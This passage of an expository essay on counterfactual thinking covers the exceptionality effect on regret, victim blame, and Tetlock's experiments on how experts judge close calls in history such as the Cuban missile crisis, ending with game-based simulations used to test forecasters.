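where p is the share of people who chose the character who did something unusual. A share of 81% gives 1.58 and a share of 92% gives about 3.1. As p approaches 100%, d grows without limit, however small a difference people have in mind. Some of the comparison studies also let people answer that both characters would feel the same, and the meta-analysis left those answers out, which inflated the figure further.

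The same caution applies to the share-switching story. Kutscher and Feldman cite a 1997 study by N'gbala and Branscombe, who found the action effect when people compared two characters but only a very weak effect when each person read about one. The 92% is good evidence that people agree on who would feel more regret, but little evidence of how much more.

The average of 0.60 combines very different results. Fillon and colleagues estimate that 88% of the variation among the 35 samples reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Norm theory suggests that breaking a strict routine should cause more regret than breaking a loose one, but the average effect was 0.42 for strict routines and 0.61 for looser ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and only five samples involved strict routines.

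In three experiments, all from one article, the effect reversed (g = −0.76), with more regret after routine behaviour. These experiments involved people whose routine was no longer their default. Fillon and colleagues illustrate this with an actress who always smokes before a performance. If she forgets her cigarette and the show flops, she may regret not smoking. But if she has resolved to quit and gives in one night, she may regret smoking.

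The alternative people imagine also depends on what the usual action would have achieved. Dixon and Byrne, in *‘If only’ counterfactuals about exceptional actions*, had students read about Peter, a card player who usually bets €10 but this time bets €30. In one experiment he lost to a player with better cards, and 50% of the students imagined him making his usual bet, while 20% imagined a bet of €20. In another he won, and 19% imagined the usual bet, while 53% imagined the €20 one, which might have won him more by drawing in another player. The students seem to have been looking for a better result, not just restoring Peter's routine, since a €20 bet was also unusual for him. However, the two experiments also differed in whether he won or lost.

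Journals may also have favoured positive results. Fillon and colleagues tested for this in several ways. One method suggested that eight studies with low results were missing, and another test for selective publication was significant, but two others found no sign of bias. Most of the corrected estimates fell between 0.55 and 0.60, and five unpublished samples gave almost the same average as the published ones. Fillon and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of publication bias.

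However, only seven of the studies had more than 100 participants, and only two articles reported preregistered work. Kutscher and Feldman wrote one of these. The other, later published as *Exceptionality Effect in Agency Attributions* (Fillon, Lantian and colleagues, 2022), also found the effect on regret in an experiment with 561 people. The effect on expected regret is therefore probably real and of moderate size.

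The evidence for an effect on compensation is weaker. The meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.39 across six samples, but the earlier compensation studies had 30 to 163 participants each. Kutscher and Feldman's near-zero results came from many more people and deserve more weight, at least for the robbery story.

### Blaming the victim

Kahneman and Miller also used mutability to explain why people blame victims of violence more than seems reasonable. People describing a crime often take the attacker's behaviour for granted and focus on what the victim did. This makes it easier to imagine the victim acting differently than to imagine the attacker doing so, and people may feel that the victim was responsible, at least in the sense that she could easily have avoided the attack. This would also explain why people who feel emotionally involved with a victim sometimes blame her more, since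 they pay more attention to her.

Kahneman and Miller give an example from Paris, where a bomb at a synagogue killed several people who happened to be walking their dogs nearby. A government official condemned the attack and singled out the "innocent passers-by". They think he was expressing a common intuition that a death is more poignant when the person was not the target, and did not mean that the other victims were guilty. But they see only a small step from that intuition to feeling that the intended targets are less innocent.

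Kahneman and Miller describe their account of victim blame as speculative, and later findings only partly fit it. In the hitchhiker story, people expected less criticism for the driver whose action was easier to mentally undo. The meta-analysis found that people recommended harsher punishment for offenders when the victim had done something unusual (g = 0.51), whereas they should have recommended milder punishment if blame simply moved from the attacker to the victim. But people also expected these victims to blame themselves more (g = 0.44).

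Ball tried to separate how normal an action was from how easily readers could think of an alternative to it. The punishments people chose depended on the combination of alternatives available to the victim and the offender, so the victim's alternatives alone don't fully explain those choices.

### Readers and people in the situation

Most of these studies ask people to predict how a character in a story would feel, but people may think differently about their own misfortunes. Girotto and colleagues tested this by having people do the envelope task themselves. Both envelopes held a nearly impossible problem, according to *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research. People who had struggled with the problem were more likely than people who only read about it to wish for something like extra time.

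A wish to avoid blame could explain part of this, but apparently not all of it. *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (Pighin, Byrne and Tentori, 2021) cites a later study in which observers who watched someone attempt the problem answered like the person attempting it. Girotto and colleagues think that each role makes different information available. For example, someone who has tried to multiply 67 by 83 in their head knows how short thirty seconds is.

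Pighin and colleagues found a similar difference in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each wins three chocolates, and if neither does, each wins one. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five. Some of the 152 students read about a player who cooperated and won nothing. Others played against a fictitious partner, and those who cooperated also won nothing.

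When asked how things could have been better, 92% of the readers changed the character's own choice, while 71% of the players changed the other player's choice. Each change amounts to pressing a different key, so neither is smaller. The change most players made would have won them three chocolates, and the change most readers made would have won only one. Another group of readers received as many chocolates as the character did and still answered like the other readers.

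Readers also expected more regret than the players reported (d = 1.13). People who read about Mr White or Mr George may overestimate regret in the same way. But Pighin and colleagues did not vary whether a choice was usual for the player, so they did not test the exceptionality effect.

Losing a few chocolates is also a poor model of serious misfortune. In 1995, Christopher Davis and colleagues reported on people who had lost a partner or child in a car accident. Between four and seven years later, 48% still had "if only" thoughts about it. These thoughts were mostly about what they themselves had done or failed to do, rather than other people's behaviour. Those who had such thoughts more often were more distressed, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person brooded in general.

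This fits emotional amplification, but the distress could also have caused the thoughts. Kutscher and Feldman describe a two-stage model in which bad feelings first prompt people to imagine alternatives, and what is normal then determines which ones.

The bereaved people focused on their own actions, like readers of stories but unlike the players in the chocolate game. Perhaps this is because the players had only one choice to reconsider, while a bereaved parent can go back over many small decisions. A related study interviewed 106 people one week after a spinal cord injury. Those who imagined how they could have prevented it blamed themselves more, even after the researchers controlled for what participants thought had caused the injury and how foreseeable they thought it was. This is close to Kahneman and Miller's suggestion about victims, except that here the victims blamed themselves.

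## How experts judge alternative histories

The readers in these studies knew only what was in a short story. Experts on world politics know far more about the events they study, so their sense of what nearly happened should be better informed, but they also have theories to defend.

Many of these theories rest on covering laws, general rules that scholars use to explain particular events. One such law is that states combine against any power that threatens to dominate them, which would explain why neither Napoleon nor Hitler kept control of Europe. Another is that nuclear weapons deter their owners from fighting each other, which would explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. An outcome that follows from a law should have been hard to avoid. Close-call counterfactuals, claims that a small change in earlier conditions would have sent history down a very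 different path, therefore conflict with these laws. For example, if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war, deterrence was less reliable than its believers suppose.

### Almost right but never almost wrong

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly turned out differently. Experts tended to reject these claims when they undermined their preferred explanation of the past. But when their own forecasts had failed, they tended to welcome claims that the predicted outcome had nearly occurred. For example, someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power could say that hardliners almost saved it in the coup of August 1991. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on need for closure, a preference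 for simple, settled explanations over open or ambiguous ones.

Each reaction can be reasonable on its own. Someone with good evidence for a law should doubt a story in which the law nearly failed, and may reasonably suspect that an exception to it was a fluke. But if experts treat a theory's successes as inevitable and its failures as flukes, no outcome can count against the theory.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014), an article on competitions in which people put probabilities on future events, notes that forecasters whose predictions haven't come true can always say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. It proposes scoring forecasters over many questions. A single claim of a near miss may be justified, since unlikely things do happen. But if a forecaster gives a 90% probability to each of a hundred unrelated outcomes and forty don't happen, the forecaster cannot plausibly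 call all forty near misses. Scholars explaining the First World War have only one case, so nobody can check their excuses in this way.

### What a small change would have led to

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, looked more closely at how experts resist close calls. Take the claim that if a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer had collided during the missile crisis, the two countries would have gone to war. A believer in nuclear deterrence could resist it in three ways:

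- Deny that the antecedent could have changed. Both navies were being careful, so a collision was never likely.
- Deny that the consequent follows. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared nuclear war too much to fight over an accident at sea.
- Say that history would have returned to its course. There might have been some shooting, but it would have frightened both leaders into much the same settlement a few days later.

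Experts who believed more strongly in the relevant law used these defences more. Belief in the law had an average correlation of 0.54 with the two defences that concern consequences (denying the consequent and returning history to its course), but only 0.29 with denying that the antecedent could have changed. Squaring these correlations shows that belief accounts for about 29% of the variation in judgements about consequences and about 8% for judgements about antecedents.

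This limits how far the minimal-rewrite rule can settle arguments. Experts with opposed theories can often agree that an alteration is small, but they disagree more about what it would have led to, and the rule does little to resolve that. Two scholars could both follow it carefully and draw opposite conclusions from the same collision.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives an example from his earlier research on political experts. Liberals and conservatives agreed that Ronald Reagan was almost assassinated in 1981, but conservatives thought the Soviet Union would probably have outlasted the 1980s if he had not been president, while liberals thought it probably would not have. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. Tetlock adds that such claims rarely feel imaginary to the people who make them. Someone who says that Reagan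 won the Cold War thinks of this as a fact about the 1980s, though it depends on a guess about what would have happened without him.

He finds a similar division over Adolf Hitler, who could easily have died in the trenches of the First World War. Some people infer that his death would have prevented the Nazi regime and the Second World War. Others expect that another far-right leader would have taken his place, or that an unstable Europe would have gone to war anyway. Almost everybody accepts that history can be diverted for a while, because they know that individuals are fallible and accidents happen, but they disagree about whether it would later return to its original course.

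The contrast between antecedents and consequences may be weaker for other kinds of change. A bullet or a collision at sea is a matter of chance on almost any theory, so theory can have little effect on judgements of it. Experts would probably disagree more about whether the Soviet Union could have become a democracy by 1945. Theory also had some influence even on judgements of what could have been different, since the figure was 0.29 rather than zero.

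Experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for settled explanations, were also more likely to reject close calls. Regressions, which estimate the influence of each factor with the others held constant, found separate effects for need for closure and belief in a covering law. The effect of need for closure suggests that loyalty to a particular theory only partly explains why experts reject close calls. Someone who dislikes open questions may resist reopening one whatever the accepted answer is. However, the regressions can't show whether experts believed in a law before they came to doubt close calls. Some may have adopted a law because they had studied many crises and concluded that accidents seldom change much.

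Only 26% to 31% of the experts whom Tetlock and Lebow approached took part. People who enjoy speculating about alternative histories may have been more willing to take part, in which case experts in general would be less open to close calls than the participants were.

### Thirteen days in October

The surveys could show that experts' theories and judgements were correlated, but not whether changing the question would change an expert's judgement. Tetlock and Lebow tested this with experiments on the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully after thirteen days.

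There are two ways to ask how close the crisis came to war. One is to ask when a peaceful ending became inevitable and how likely it was before that. The other is to ask when all the more violent endings became impossible and how likely they were before that. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two probabilities should sum to 1 on any day.

In the first experiment, with 76 experts, one group estimated the chance of peace and another the chance of war, and the two estimates summed to 1.19. This would happen if, for example, the first group put the chance of peace at 70%, leaving 30% for war, and the second put the chance of war at 49%. Tetlock fairly describes the two sets of answers as rough mirror images, but the excess over 1 shows that each group judged the outcome it was asked about to be somewhat more likely than the other group's estimate implied.

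The second experiment, with 64 experts, added unpacking, which means splitting a broad class of outcomes into specific cases and judging each separately. Experts divided the violent endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether there were more than 100 casualties, then divided the deadlier endings by whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The sum of their estimates for these six possibilities replaced the single estimate for war. Among experts with a low need for closure, those who unpacked the violent endings gave probabilities that summed to 1.38, compared with 1.12 for those who did not.

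Unpacking also weakened the correlation between theory and judgement, from 0.61 to 0.27. The drop is large, but the samples were small. If the 64 experts were split evenly between two conditions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

A third experiment found the same pattern for the rise of the West, the centuries-long process by which Western powers came to dominate much of the world. The probabilities summed to 1.41 with unpacking and 1.09 without. The missile crisis, by contrast, lasted less than two weeks and depended on the decisions of a few men, so the similar totals probably result more from the method of questioning than from either episode.

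One explanation is the simulation heuristic. Because "a more violent ending" is vague, an expert may imagine only one or two versions of it before answering. Naming six versions makes each of them easier to imagine. Norm theory suggests another reason why the totals are too high, which is that judgments of normality, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed sum. Daniel Kahneman, who attended Tetlock's 2015 class, suggested there that counterfactuals are about "propensities", such as the explosiveness of a situation, and that people find these much easier to think about than probabilities. The same crisis can seem highly prone to each of several outcomes, such as a naval battle, an invasion and a nuclear exchange.

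### Correcting hindsight or inventing possibilities

On one reading, unpacking corrects hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Experts know that the crisis ended peacefully and can explain why, so they forget how many other endings once seemed possible. Listing those endings brings them back to mind. The weaker correlation with theory fits this account, since it suggests that experts were thinking about the particular dangers of October 1962 instead of deducing the answer from a general law. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that many experts can surprise themselves when they work through a what-if scenario.

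The other reading is that unpacking makes outcomes seem more likely without any reason. Probabilities that sum to 1.38 cannot all be right, and the experts who gave them were less coherent than those who answered the simpler question. They were also the most tolerant of ambiguity. Their openness made them less dependent on a single theory, but it also led them to assign too much probability to too many scenarios. Tetlock reports the same effect when people consider several possible futures.

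The sums show that at least one estimate is too high, but not which one, so we can't use them to choose between the two readings. Experts who gave peace 97% and war 3% would be coherent but might still be badly wrong about how dangerous the crisis was. Tetlock and Lebow inferred hindsight bias from how the experts' answers changed, but none of the three experiments measured what the experts had believed before they knew the outcome.

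Tetlock describes a 2005 study in which forecasters tried to recall predictions they had made before the events, so their memories could be checked against their earlier answers. Those who first thought about other ways things could have turned out remembered their predictions better. This is better evidence that imagining alternatives can reduce hindsight bias. It does not show that the alternatives were as likely as people thought at the time, because a forecaster can accurately remember a prediction that was wrong.

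Part of the excess could also come from adding up six rough estimates. A probability cannot go below zero, so errors in judging very unlikely events tend to push the estimates up. Suppose an expert thinks each of the six violent endings had a 2% chance, for a total of 12%, but never writes down a number smaller than 5%. The written estimates would then add up to 30%. The gap between 1.38 and 1.12 is just over four percentage points per ending, which careless rounding could easily produce. Such rounding could also weaken the correlation with theory, because noisier answers follow any belief less closely.

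A useful control would be to unpack peace as well, into endings such as a public exchange of missiles, a quiet Soviet withdrawal and a long blockade that both sides eventually abandoned. If this raised the estimate of peace by a similar amount, the extra probability of war would look like an effect of how the question was asked. Rescaling the answers to sum to 1 doesn't remove the problem, since the rescaled probability of war could still depend on how finely war was divided.

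Tetlock and Lebow found no effect of adding more scenarios. This is some evidence against the idea that each new story makes the alternatives seem more likely. It suggests instead that they seem more likely because people have to put a separate number on each case. But the groups were so small that the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking about history in both ways and adjusting the answers until they fit together. An expert who has put peace at 70% and the violent endings at 68% then has to decide which estimate to give up. This helps by exposing the conflict, but the expert can resolve it only with the same intuitions that produced it.

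### Histories that can be run again

Counterfactuals are necessary because, as Lebow (2009) puts it, "we cannot rerun the tape of history". The political scientist Ian Lustick has long argued that computers offer a partial substitute, because a researcher can build a model of a society and run it thousands of times. Lustick criticised Tetlock for dismissing this approach as impractical, but the two later made the case for it together in *The simulation manifesto* (Lustick and Tetlock, 2021), where they argue that collecting more data is not enough to forecast world politics.

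One of their examples is the 2013 election in Bangladesh, which they analysed with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals or groups follow set rules. *An Agent-Based Model of Counterfactual Opportunities for Reducing Atrocities in Syria, 2011-2014* (2019) applies the method to the past, comparing the likelihood of civilian casualties under several changed conditions, including American retaliation in 2013 after Assad crossed the "red line" and a war without Iranian intervention.

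Unlike mental simulation, a model of this kind produces an actual count of outcomes, and its builder has to state every assumption. But whether the count also holds for Syria depends on the model's rules, and nobody can check the result against a Syria in which Iran stayed out. A researcher who believes in deterrence, for example, could build a model in which leaders back down and then find that nuclear war is rare.

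Researchers can check counterfactual judgements only where they can find out what would have happened. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FOCUS to test such judgements. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview from when he was working on the programme, Tetlock explains why it used the strategy game *Civilization 5*. Events in the game are complex and partly random, and early ones shape later ones, as in real history. But in the game, researchers can find out whether the Incas would have gone to war with the Swedes after some earlier change. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that skill in the game would carry over to the real world.

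*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one competition from this research, in which teams of three studied a simulated game and then judged what would have happened under changed conditions. Each team spent twelve hours over six days and answered 18 questions. Widmer and colleagues compared several ways of combining the members' answers with a simple average. The best method included each person's earlier forecast as well as the final one, and it lowered the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members whose language showed more "dialectical thinking", roughly a readiness to weigh opposing considerations, lowered it by 0.0041.

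Weighting people by how accurate they were about what actually happened in the game increased the error by 0.0019. In 2015, a member of Tetlock's class asked how anyone could assess claims about what would have happened in Iraq if the United States had not invaded. Tetlock suggested that forecasters who had correctly predicted the results of the invasion might also deserve more trust about the history without it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this would work only if both judgements drew on the same kind of knowledge. The result from the games gives some support to Axelrod's caution, but the differences are tiny and come from a single competition.

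In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a similar game, mainly to test language models. They copy a saved game at turn 60, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and let the altered game continue. They can score forecasts about the altered world against what happens in it. The forecasters don't know how either version ends, so the test avoids hindsight bias but cannot measure it. Lee and colleagues describe these altered games as demonstrations. Their human pilot had only ten participants, who made ordinary forecasts and on average did about as well as someone spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

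They also propose running a game many times from the same starting position with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. The missile crisis experiments had no such frequency to compare estimates with. Researchers could tell players how one game ended, ask them to estimate the chance of other endings, with and without unpacking, and see which estimates came closer to the actual frequencies.
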